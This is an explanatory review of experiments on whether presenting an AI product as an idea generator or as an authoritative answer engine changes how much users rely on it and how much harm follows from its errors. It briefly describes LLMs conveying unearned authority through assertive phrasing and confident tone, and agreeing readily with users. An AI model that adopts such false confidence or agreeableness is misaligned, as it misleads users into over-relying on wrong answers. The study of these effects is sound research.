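# AI Products as Idea Generators or Authorities: Effects on User Reliance and Harm

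## The two roles, and how reliance on an AI is measured

A company can present its AI product as an idea generator, which offers suggestions for the user to judge, or as an answer engine, which gives the answer to a question, often a single answer placed above its sources. Today's chatbots and AI search answers run on large language models (LLMs), systems trained to predict text, and the same LLM can write in either style. A product's role framing is everything that shows users which role the AI plays, from the marketing to the form of the replies. The practical question is whether this framing changes how much people rely on the AI and how much harm follows when the AI is wrong.

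Suppose someone whose ring and little fingers have been numb for a week asks a chatbot why. An answer engine replies that the cause is a pinched nerve at the elbow, and that it will settle in a few weeks if the person stops leaning on that arm. An idea generator also lists a pinched nerve at the elbow first, because that nerve serves those two fingers, and adds that numbness that gets worse when the arm is bent would support this explanation. It then suggests a trapped nerve in the neck, which would be more likely if the person also had neck pain, and carpal tunnel syndrome, though this usually spares the little finger. It ends by listing signs that call for an ambulance, such as sudden weakness in the face or arm.

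The first reply is quicker to read and easier to act on if the elbow is the cause. But if the cause is the neck, that reply gives the person no way to find out. The second reply lists the neck second, which helps only a person who reads that far and can weigh the reasons.

Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction for human advice. In *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, Dalal and Bonaccio (2010) distinguished four types: a recommendation for one option, a recommendation against one, information about the options, and guidance on how to decide. An answer engine gives recommendations, while an idea generator mostly gives information. People in their two studies valued recommendations in some contexts but often preferred information. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that people could welcome being told to "go for option X" when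 they had explicitly asked an expert. Many chatbot users would say they are doing exactly that, so the finding does not settle which role they would want, let alone which would leave them better off.

### Four layers of role framing

An AI product can be framed as an idea generator or an authority in four layers. The outermost is the product's name and marketing. The second is the terms of use and any disclaimer that the AI may be wrong or is no substitute for a professional. The third is the form of the output, such as one answer in large type or a list of possibilities. The fourth is the model's manner, meaning how certain it sounds, whether it raises objections to its own suggestion and how readily it agrees with the user.

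Marketers tend to write the first layer, lawyers the second and designers the third, while the fourth comes largely out of training, so the layers may not match. A health app might have "doctor" in its name, terms that limit it to general information, a screen with room for one diagnosis and a model that writes "you have". Its terms would then conflict with the other three layers, which present it as an authority. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, discussed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), the airline argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information. A logo above the chat window also frames the chatbot's role, though Blanchard and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied how a branded interface affects users' judgment.

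The fourth layer can convey authority that nobody at the company chose to convey. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists citations, structured responses, assertive phrasing and a confident tone among the ways LLMs mimic experts. Readers also take an unhedged statement as confident.

Because the layers are separate, studying one reveals little about the others. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people LLM advice on hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and on the number of beans in a jar. Some participants saw an extra sentence reminding them to verify the advice. Others saw advice that led up to the answer without stating it. The extra sentence helped people choose when to follow the advice on the LSAT questions but not on the jars. In both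 tasks, leaving the answer unstated made people stick to their own view more often when the advice was bad, but the advice took them much longer to read. Researchers who tested only the extra sentence, and only on the jars, would have concluded that framing does not matter.

### What counts as reliance

People rely on an AI when they let its output change what they decide or do. Trust is an attitude, and people can report it without acting on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and warn that high trust in a system doesn't show that people use it well. A person may also distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway.

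People's stated reliance on an AI is loosely related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), stated reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation. The gap was wider in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after a live chat with an LLM, after a live chat with another participant, or with no advice. They rated the LLM far more trustworthy than the human adviser (a difference of 0.92 standard deviations), yet average donations were £25.80, £28.30 and £30.40 respectively, with no statistically significant difference between any two groups. These results don't clearly show that trust has little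 effect on behaviour, because when the advisers named a sum, the LLM and the humans named almost the same one on average (£36.70 and £35.90), so extra trust in the LLM could have made little difference to donations.

"Reliance" sometimes refers to people's intentions rather than their behavior. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chat interface with a dashboard, reports "intended reliance", meaning participants' stated willingness to use the system again. Framing an AI product differently could raise that figure without changing any decision people make with it.

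Three more terms depend on whether the AI was right. Over-reliance means the user ends up wrong when the AI's advice was wrong, usually by following it. Under-reliance means the user ends up wrong when the advice was right, usually by ignoring it. Appropriate reliance means the user follows the AI when it is right and doesn't when it is wrong.

### The experiment behind most of the numbers

Most of the evidence comes from a design called the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. A "judge" gives a first answer, receives advice, and then gives a final answer (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*). Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before and after the advice.

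When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a jar holds 300 beans, sees advice of 500 and settles on 400 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. Bo and colleagues dropped such outliers, including a participant who went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, a weight of −69.3.

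*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies, nearly all with human advisers, and found that people making estimates move about one-third of the way to the advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters with a single AI adviser gave its forecast a weight of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79). The tasks differ too much to conclude from these figures that people heed AI advisers twice as much as human ones.

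Averages of this kind also obscure the fact that most people in the jar task either stayed close to their first guess or adopted the advice almost entirely. Bo and colleagues observed some movement towards the advice in 79.7% of trials and near-total adoption in 32.7%, so a reported "reliance rate" can more than double depending on which cut-off is used.

When a question has a right and a wrong answer, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe how competing definitions of reliance classify these combinations. Of the 22 studies, ten judged reliance by the final answer alone, ten counted only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI, and two used a third scheme based on the AI's influence on the user.

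| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Judged by final answer | Judged only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
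| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The argument for leaving out cases of agreement is that a person who was wrong from the start, got the same wrong advice and stayed wrong may not have been influenced by the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes more generally that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first decision and the advice coincide. In the study behind *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw advice only when it contradicted their first answer. They were aware of this, so any advice they saw signaled disagreement, unlike advice from a chatbot.

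Leaving out agreement can miss the effect of advice on confidence, though. Schultze and colleagues found that people often gave zero weight to advice close to their own estimate but still became more confident because of it. If the person with numb fingers already suspects the elbow and the chatbot agrees, the stricter count doesn't include this as reliance, even if the person then cancels a doctor's appointment.

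Giving a first answer can also reduce reliance. In several studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, people who had made no estimate of their own ended up closer to the advice. Bo and colleagues defend asking for a first answer because it gets paid participants to engage with the task as a student or worker would, and they consider the over-reliance found without it artificially high. That seems right for people who check their own work against a chatbot. But many people ask a chatbot before they have thought about the matter at all, and the standard experiment probably understates their reliance.

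Researchers also disagree about whether reliance should be judged by its outcome. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, quotes an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. By the definitions above, an unsure person who follows the AI when it happens to be wrong has over-relied, even though following it was sensible. Judging reliance by outcomes is suitable for counting harm, but it is a poor way to decide whether users were careless.

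An idea generator may give no advice in the experiment's sense, which is a harder problem for comparing the two roles. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user choosing between A and B with an LLM that argues for both and recommends neither. Weight of advice can't be measured in that case. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output ends up in the user's own work, whether users click through to sources, and whether they achieve what they set out to do. A fair comparison has to use a measure that applies to both roles, and the simplest is whether the final decision was right.

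### Why a role might change behaviour

In the judge-advisor account, the user has their own view and decides how much weight to give an adviser's. The most obvious factor is the adviser's credibility. Kämmer and colleagues report that people use advice more when the adviser has expertise and confidence, and *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) adds that people infer expertise from a track record, from experience or even from confidence alone. New users haven't seen an AI's track record, so they may have to judge its expertise by its name and tone. A humbler role should therefore reduce the weight people give the AI, though probably not to zero. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites experiments in which people still moved about 10% of the way towards advice they considered bad.

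Another part of the account suggests the opposite effect. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) explain that people discount advice partly because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. An idea generator that lists reasons for and against its suggestions shows users more of that reasoning, which could make the suggestions more persuasive. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

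A product's role may also change how much effort checking takes. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things that studies often conflate: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and letting it affect the decision. In their review, links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, plausibly because they make checking easier, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Offering options with reasons could have either effect. The reasons give the user something to test, but three possibilities take longer to test than one, and Passi and colleagues warn that when checking takes more effort, users tend to treat fluency and length as signs of accuracy.

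A product's role may also affect what people ask it. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, people asked the LLM more factual and ethical questions than they asked the human adviser, and more often asked it outright for advice. The LLM's suggestions also depended on how it was asked. When asked directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but in conversation it suggested giving less than £37 on average. People might likewise ask an answer engine "what is this?" and an idea generator "what could this be?", but this is a guess, because the experiment compared an LLM with a human, not two framings of one LLM.

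### From error to harm

An AI's wrong answer causes harm when the user accepts it and acts on it in a way that does damage, and nobody catches the mistake in time. Role framing mainly affects whether the user accepts the answer, which is only one of these conditions, so less reliance does not necessarily mean less harm.

Reducing how often users follow an AI's answers can cost them more correct answers than it spares them wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and users follow 60% of both the right and the wrong answers, or 570 correct and 30 wrong. The company then gives the AI a less authoritative role, and users follow 50% of each, or 475 correct and 25 wrong. Users now follow 5 fewer wrong answers, but also 95 fewer correct ones.

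That is 19 correct answers for each error, so the idea-generator role is better for users only if following a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as following a correct one does good. That may be true of a drug dose, but it is surely not true of a choice of restaurant. If a share *e* of answers is wrong, the break-even ratio is (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 4 when a fifth of the answers are wrong and 99 when one in a hundred is. Users therefore lose more from blanket caution as the AI improves, and at some level of accuracy a plain recommendation will serve them better than a list of options.

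The effect of rejecting an AI's answer also depends heavily on what the user does instead. A user who ignores a correct answer loses nothing if they reach it some other way. Someone who doubts a chatbot's wrong diagnosis gains little if they then decide that their numbness is nothing serious.

The example assumed that users grow equally wary of correct and wrong answers. Suppose instead that, in its new role, the product gives users reasons they can test, and they still follow 60% of the correct answers but only 40% of the wrong ones. Followed errors then fall from 30 to 20, twice the reduction of the humbler design in the example, while total reliance falls only from 60% to 59%.

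Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare real decisions with those of an ideally rational person who has the same information. Real decisions fall short partly because people follow the AI too often or too seldom overall. The rest of the shortfall, which the paper calls discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions. This loss can be large even when people follow the AI at the right overall rate. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, yet their final accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

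A score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. When an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without (37.7% and 40.0% in one comparison), and the study found no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

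Real interventions often resemble the humbler role in the invented example. The three interventions that Bo and colleagues tested tended to reduce reliance on both good and bad advice, except for the reminder on the LSAT questions. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI playing devil's advocate consistently lowered over-reliance and raised under-reliance, whether it performed well or badly.

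## Experiments that change only how the AI is described

The cleanest test of role framing keeps the AI's answers fixed and changes only how the AI is described to people beforehand. If two randomly assigned groups read the same answers and decide differently, the description is the likely cause. In most of these experiments, the description affected people's opinions of the AI more clearly than their behavior.

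### Machine, tool or companion

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, all under five minutes long, or no video. The "machine" video explained that an LLM writes by predicting the next word. The "tool" video covered uses such as summarizing text and brainstorming. The "companion" video suggested that an LLM could connect with users as a social partner. The tool video comes closest to presenting the LLM as an idea generator, although brainstorming was only one of the uses it covered.

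Participants then rated how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The average on a seven-point scale was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The machine and tool videos had no visible effect on these beliefs but did affect attitudes. Viewers of the tool video rated their trust in LLM output at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 after the companion video. They also felt more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted than people who saw no video (5.39 against 4.70). These results do not suggest that hearing about uses like brainstorming made people warier.

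Nine months later, the team showed the same videos to 604 new participants and then measured their behaviour. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance so that half were wrong and half contradicted themselves, with every combination of the two included.

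| Video | Final answers that matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.487). Each percentage has a margin of error of roughly five points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one. Participants also gave no answer of their own before seeing Theta's, so the experiment measured how often they agreed with Theta, not how much it influenced them. They agreed more often when Theta was wrong (79.7%) than when it was right (70.7%), and Chen and colleagues think many may have already held the same mistaken beliefs.

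The one exception involved answers that contradicted themselves. All groups agreed with these less often than with consistent answers (62.3% against 85.2%), but people who had watched the machine video agreed with them least, at 57.1%. They still agreed with 87.3% of the consistent answers, so they had not become warier in general. Perhaps learning how an LLM produces text made them read it more closely. This may not have saved them from errors, because half of the self-contradicting answers were right. Rejecting more of them would mean rejecting as many right answers as wrong ones, unless viewers could tell which were which, and the analysis of reliance didn't test that. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error, so the same vigilance might be more useful.

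These questions had low stakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that messaging might matter more when people are uncertain and the stakes are high, as with medical advice. It might also matter less, if people ignore the marketing when they have something to lose.

### When even stated trust stays put

In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) gave 280 Italian participants one of three texts: a history of AI, an account of its technical abilities or a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then rated imaginary AI systems in medicine, insurance and personal relationships. The text had no significant effect on trust in this preregistered experiment (F = 1.60, p = 0.203). Willingness to comply with the system also did not differ significantly, averaging 4.51 out of 7 after the technical text, 4.25 after the history and 4.30 after the recipe.

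Neither text about AI gave the system a role, so this null result bears only indirectly on idea generators. The scenarios are more relevant because half described a system that recommends something and half described one that generates something. Guidi and colleagues had predicted that participants would trust the generative systems more because of the hype around them, but participants trusted the recommenders more (F = 24.15, p < 0.001). The gap appeared in insurance and relationships but not in medicine, where the generative system wrote a diet plan, which is arguably a recommendation. People may give more authority to a system that recommends than to one that produces material. But each field had only one task of each kind, so the result could also reflect the particular tasks, and participants saw no output they could rely on.

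Describing an AI favorably can raise people's expectations without improving their performance. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who read that an AI was adapting a task to their physiology rated their own performance higher, but their error rate didn't change significantly. Lowering expectations seems harder. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants performed better and gave positive ratings even after reading a negative description of a sham AI. Those who had understood the description expected less, but it influenced them less than the high hopes they already had for AI. Users will bring the same hopes to a product that modestly offers "ideas to consider".

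Describing an AI modestly can also attract users. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports that metaphors suggesting low competence made people more willing to adopt an AI agent and cooperate with it. The extra use could cancel the benefit of a humbler role. For example, if users follow 50% of answers instead of 60% but ask 20% more questions, they follow as many wrong answers as before.

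### Descriptions given before people write

A description did seem to change behaviour in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), by Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues. The 149 participants, from India and the United States, each wrote two short pieces, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave, while GPT-4o suggested ways to complete their sentences. Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions. The same model made the suggestions whether or not participants saw the chart, and most suggestions were neutral on the values shown.

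Gao and colleagues measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI. This share was 36.4% among people who didn't see the chart and 23.8% among those who saw it straight away, a moderate effect (d = −0.40). The essays of those who saw it straight away also resembled one another less. They accepted about as many suggestions as people who didn't see the chart (7.7% of those offered, against 8.7%), so the difference seems to lie mostly in how much they wrote themselves. The paper's headline figure of a 20% reduction averages this group with two other groups that also saw the chart but whose reliance didn't fall significantly.

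The order of the tasks weakens the result. People who saw no chart filled in a survey about their own values before writing, while the group with the large fall filled it in afterwards, so the groups differed in survey timing as well as in whether they saw the chart. A fairer comparison is among people who took the survey first, and the difference between those who then saw the chart and those who didn't was not significant. The statistical test also appears to have counted each person's two essays as independent, which overstates its precision. Gao and colleagues suggest that comparing their own values with the AI's led people to see it as more human or to find the chart simplistic, but the survey itself may be a simpler explanation.

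Even a firm result would be weak evidence about harm, because these essays had no wrong answers to copy. The chart also described the AI's opinions rather than its role.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested training that presented AI in a role closer to that of an idea generator. The participants were 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all using Microsoft Copilot. One group learned to treat it as a "thought partner" and a "smart intern", and practised refining their requests. The other had standard training in its features. On a writing task marked out of 20, the first group averaged 18.1 and the second 17.3, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.223). More than two-thirds of all documents got full marks, which left little room for a difference to appear.

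The researchers then compared the share of documents with perfect scores, which was 77.0% in the "thought partner" group and 61.8% in the other. But they chose this comparison after seeing the results, and the two groups worked at different times of day. In addition, 55% of the "thought partner" group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the other group, so the people who persevered may simply have been the better writers. The training also did not clearly change how people saw Copilot. Belief in AI as a thought partner rose by 0.24 points on a five-point scale in the "thought partner" group and by 0.08 in the other, and the difference was not significant. Farach and colleagues measured the quality of the documents but not whether employees passed on Copilot's mistakes.

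### The same advice under different names

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, wrote advice on eight money problems in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum. The facts and recommendation for each problem were the same in all three styles. The 285 American adults in the study saw the advice with the correct source label, an incorrect one or none.

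When AI-style advice carried an expert's label instead of no label, readers thought it fitted the situation better and was of higher quality (d = 0.47 for both). This figure is from a descriptive analysis, but the main analysis, which combined the expert and forum labels, gave a similar one (d = 0.42). The wrong labels did not significantly raise how much people said they would trust or rely on the advice. Correct labels raised the rating for fit almost as much (d = 0.40) but no other rating, so part of that gain may come from having any label. Wording had a larger effect than labels, and readers preferred the planner's style on eight of ten measures even when they saw no label. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) also reports that an expert's style raised readers' appraisal of financial advice more than an expert's label did (standardized effects of 0.334 and 0.190).

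An expert label may also make readers scrutinize advice less. Kapadia and colleagues found that readers noticed differences in how misleading the advice seemed when it had an AI label, but mostly noticed differences in readability when it had an expert label. If this finding holds up, calling an AI an expert would make its bad advice harder to spot, which matters more than a small rise in average ratings. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the participants made no financial decisions.

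The effect of a label also depends on who reads it. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes an experiment in which human experts wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Members of the public may even prefer advice from an algorithm. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore in which people making estimates and forecasts were more receptive to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Such studies may disagree partly because they introduce the advisers differently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites evidence that descriptions of the human and the algorithm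 affect how competent each one seems, and that people's behaviour changes accordingly.

Few of these experiments measured how far people moved towards the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* did so with a forecasting game, in which 69 people on a university course saw preset numbers under three labels, "enterprise AI", "personal AI" and "human expert". The pooled estimate of the weight people gave the advice was 0.65 for the enterprise AI, the figure given earlier, and 0.55 for each of the other two. Averaging each person's weight instead reverses the order, with 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. Everyone also saw the labels in the same order and on different tasks, so the game gives no good reason to think that the label mattered.

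None of these experiments labeled the same answer "some ideas" for half the participants and "the answer" for the rest. An experiment that did would directly test the choice a developer faces, and it would be cheap to run.

### From a first meeting to regular use

A single session can miss effects that take time to appear. In an investment game described in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people at first took up advice at almost the same rate whether it came from a "human" (56%) or an algorithm (57.7%). By the seventh day of the game, uptake was 16.3 percentage points higher for the algorithm. By the tenth day, the gap had shrunk to about seven points and was no longer significant, so the peak may have been partly chance.

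Experience with an AI can also weaken the effect of how it was described. Among Chen and colleagues' participants who saw the companion video, those who had already worked through Theta's eight answers credited LLMs with less cognitive ability than those who hadn't (5.41 versus 5.83 out of 7). The same was true of participants who saw the tool video.

Once people can see whether an AI is right, its record probably matters far more than its description. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an LLM that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable LLM 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. That 46-point gap is much larger than the two-point difference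 between Chen and colleagues' videos, though the tasks were different. Without feedback, the LLM that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. A user who asks about a train time soon learns whether the AI was right, but one who asks about a symptom may never find out, so any effect of the description could last much longer.

The way an AI is described can also change how people write to it, and therefore how it replies. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues asked about 300 people to try a chatbot for mental health support. They told one group that it had no motives, another that it was empathetic and a third that it was manipulative and wanted to sell them something. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, most people in each group had the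 kind of experience they had been led to expect. People who expected a caring chatbot wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer in response. This happened with the language model GPT-3 but not with ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment when they recommend short statements about a model's goals and limits to reduce over-reliance. It only weakly supports that recommendation, because participants rated the chatbot as a companion and had no wrong answers to accept or reject. But it does show that a description can change the conversation, which can't happen when the answers are prepared in advance, as Theta's were.

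## Experiments in which the AI offers options instead of an answer

Describing an AI differently has little effect on decisions if its answers stay the same. People do decide differently, though not always better, when the AI is designed to set out several options, argue against the user's choice, ask questions or sometimes give no advice.

### Recommending, analysing and objecting

An early direct test of such roles was *Beyond Recommender*, in which 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. For each item, participants chose a category, saw the AI's help and chose again. Each participant had an AI in one of three roles:

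- The Recommender named the most probable category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The Analyzer highlighted words for and against every category and marked two categories as likely, but didn't choose between them.
- The Devil's Advocate highlighted only words that counted against the participant's choice and pointed to an alternative, even when the AI's own prediction matched that choice.

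The AI's accuracy also varied. Some participants had a model that was right on 90% of the items and others had one that was right on 65%, and they were told in the instructions which one they had. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 80% right, so one model was more accurate than unaided people and the other was less accurate.

With the accurate model, the Recommender led to more correct final answers than the Analyzer (p < 0.001) or the Devil's Advocate (p < 0.05). People under-relied more on the other two roles, missing correct answers that the Recommender would have given them outright. With the weak model, people over-relied less on the Analyzer than on the Recommender (p < 0.001). Their final answers also tended to be most accurate with the Analyzer, but only its lead over the Devil's Advocate was statistically significant.

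Participants were reluctant to keep using the Devil's Advocate at either level of model accuracy. When the model was less accurate, they preferred to continue with the Analyzer, which also left them feeling freest to decide for themselves. A product can therefore offer options without becoming less pleasant to use, although constant objections probably make it less so.

The experiment was small, with just over 20 people in each of its six groups. The accurate model made two mistakes in 20 items, so each person's over-reliance on it was measured from just two answers. The models were simple text classifiers that could highlight words but not write arguments. An LLM can make a fluent case for every category, including the wrong ones, so its options might be harder to judge.

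### Making people think before they see the advice

Everyone in *Beyond Recommender* had to answer before seeing any help, so even the Recommender required more of people than an ordinary answer engine does. Asking for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people must think before they accept its advice. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, describe three other forms: making people request the advice, making them wait 30 seconds for it, and showing them the AI's explanation without its conclusion. In Bo and colleagues' study, the advice that left the answer unstated worked much like the last of these.

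Cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance without improving decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) summarizes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to request an AI's advice or wait for it. They over-relied on the advice less than people who saw it and its explanation immediately, but they performed no better overall. Le and colleagues write that cognitive forcing also takes more time and reduces trust. They cite studies in which radiologists used an AI's advice less when they answered first, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

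In these cases, people seem to have relied on the AI less without getting better at choosing when to rely on it. But in an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, people who saw an explanation but no recommendation made better decisions and learned more about the subject. Le and colleagues suggest that the answer was easier to work out from the explanation in that experiment.

### Weighing the user's own hypotheses

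Tim Miller proposed a more thorough change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023). With his "evaluative AI", the user decides which hypothesis to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. The AI can rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend one. Someone with numb fingers who suspects a pinched nerve at the elbow could ask for the evidence for and against that, then do the same for a pinched nerve in the neck. Miller intended this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes.

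Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea on 302 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, using six features such as the house's age and location. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they didn't know which price it supported. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, also without a prediction.

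| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence without the prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Hiding the AI's prediction was enough to lower over-reliance by about 20 percentage points. But people who saw evidence for only one price, without being told which, also missed many of the AI's correct answers. Those who saw evidence on all three prices missed far fewer, so their reliance was both lower and better matched to when the AI was right. They also took no longer than the group that saw the prediction. The figures for the two groups that saw no prediction measure only how often their answers agreed with the AI's.

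The result depends heavily on how often the AI was wrong. Le and colleagues chose houses so that it was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people agree with it less. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate AI, showing evidence on all three prices would stop helping once the AI was right about three-quarters of the time, or perhaps sooner, since people who reject a wrong price may still choose another wrong one. This fits *Beyond Recommender*, in which the Analyzer did well with a model that was right 65% of the time and badly with one that was right 90% of the time.

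Kornowicz tested Miller's idea with an AI that was right in 15 of 20 cases and found no benefit. The 375 participants, all in Germany, saw 20 characteristics of each of four people, such as age, education and health, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. They could earn up to £6 for accuracy. The "evaluative" group could click one button for evidence that the income was above the median and another for evidence that it was below.

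Kornowicz scored the estimates by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Help | Average error | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

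The differences in error were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), and four estimates per person give a noisy score, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. People who could request evidence took about a quarter longer than those who saw only a recommendation, a statistically significant difference, with no sign of better estimates.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Le and colleagues' results suggest there would be no difference when the AI is right about three-quarters of the time, although one experiment was about income and the other about house prices. Participants in Kornowicz's experiment also had to ask for the evidence, and only 63% looked at both sides every time. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group that saw all the evidence automatically didn't do significantly better either.

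### Whether options make people think

Kornowicz's participants who could request evidence from the AI seem to have thought less for themselves than the others did, contrary to a common argument for offering options. When describing how they had made their estimates, they mentioned an average of 1.6 characteristics of the person in the case, compared with 2.0 among those who saw a recommendation and 3.1 among those without AI help. The AI's summary of the evidence may have replaced their own examination of the case. Some may also have considered the same characteristics but described them as the AI's evidence.

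Le and colleagues found something similar when they asked another 95 people to explain their choices. Those with evidence on all three prices used the AI's evidence more often than the other groups and drew less on their own knowledge of houses. But they also gained a sense of the AI's uncertainty. When the evidence for two prices was about equally strong, they noticed and said they were unsure, which a single prediction would not have prompted them to do.

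Options may help mainly by showing how uncertain the AI is. In an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues that Kornowicz cites, people classified images more accurately when they saw a list of the AI's most likely answers. The lists were made with conformal prediction, which generally gives more options when the model is less certain. A chatbot that always offers three possibilities would not convey uncertainty in this way.

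Research on LLMs also suggests that offering options and making people think are different things. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to invent new uses for car features such as cameras and speakers. One group worked alone and another chatted freely with GPT-4.1. The other three groups wrote a first idea and then got one of these kinds of help from the same model:

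- Suggestions: it offered three alternative ideas and then three ways to develop the idea, and the participant wrote the final version.
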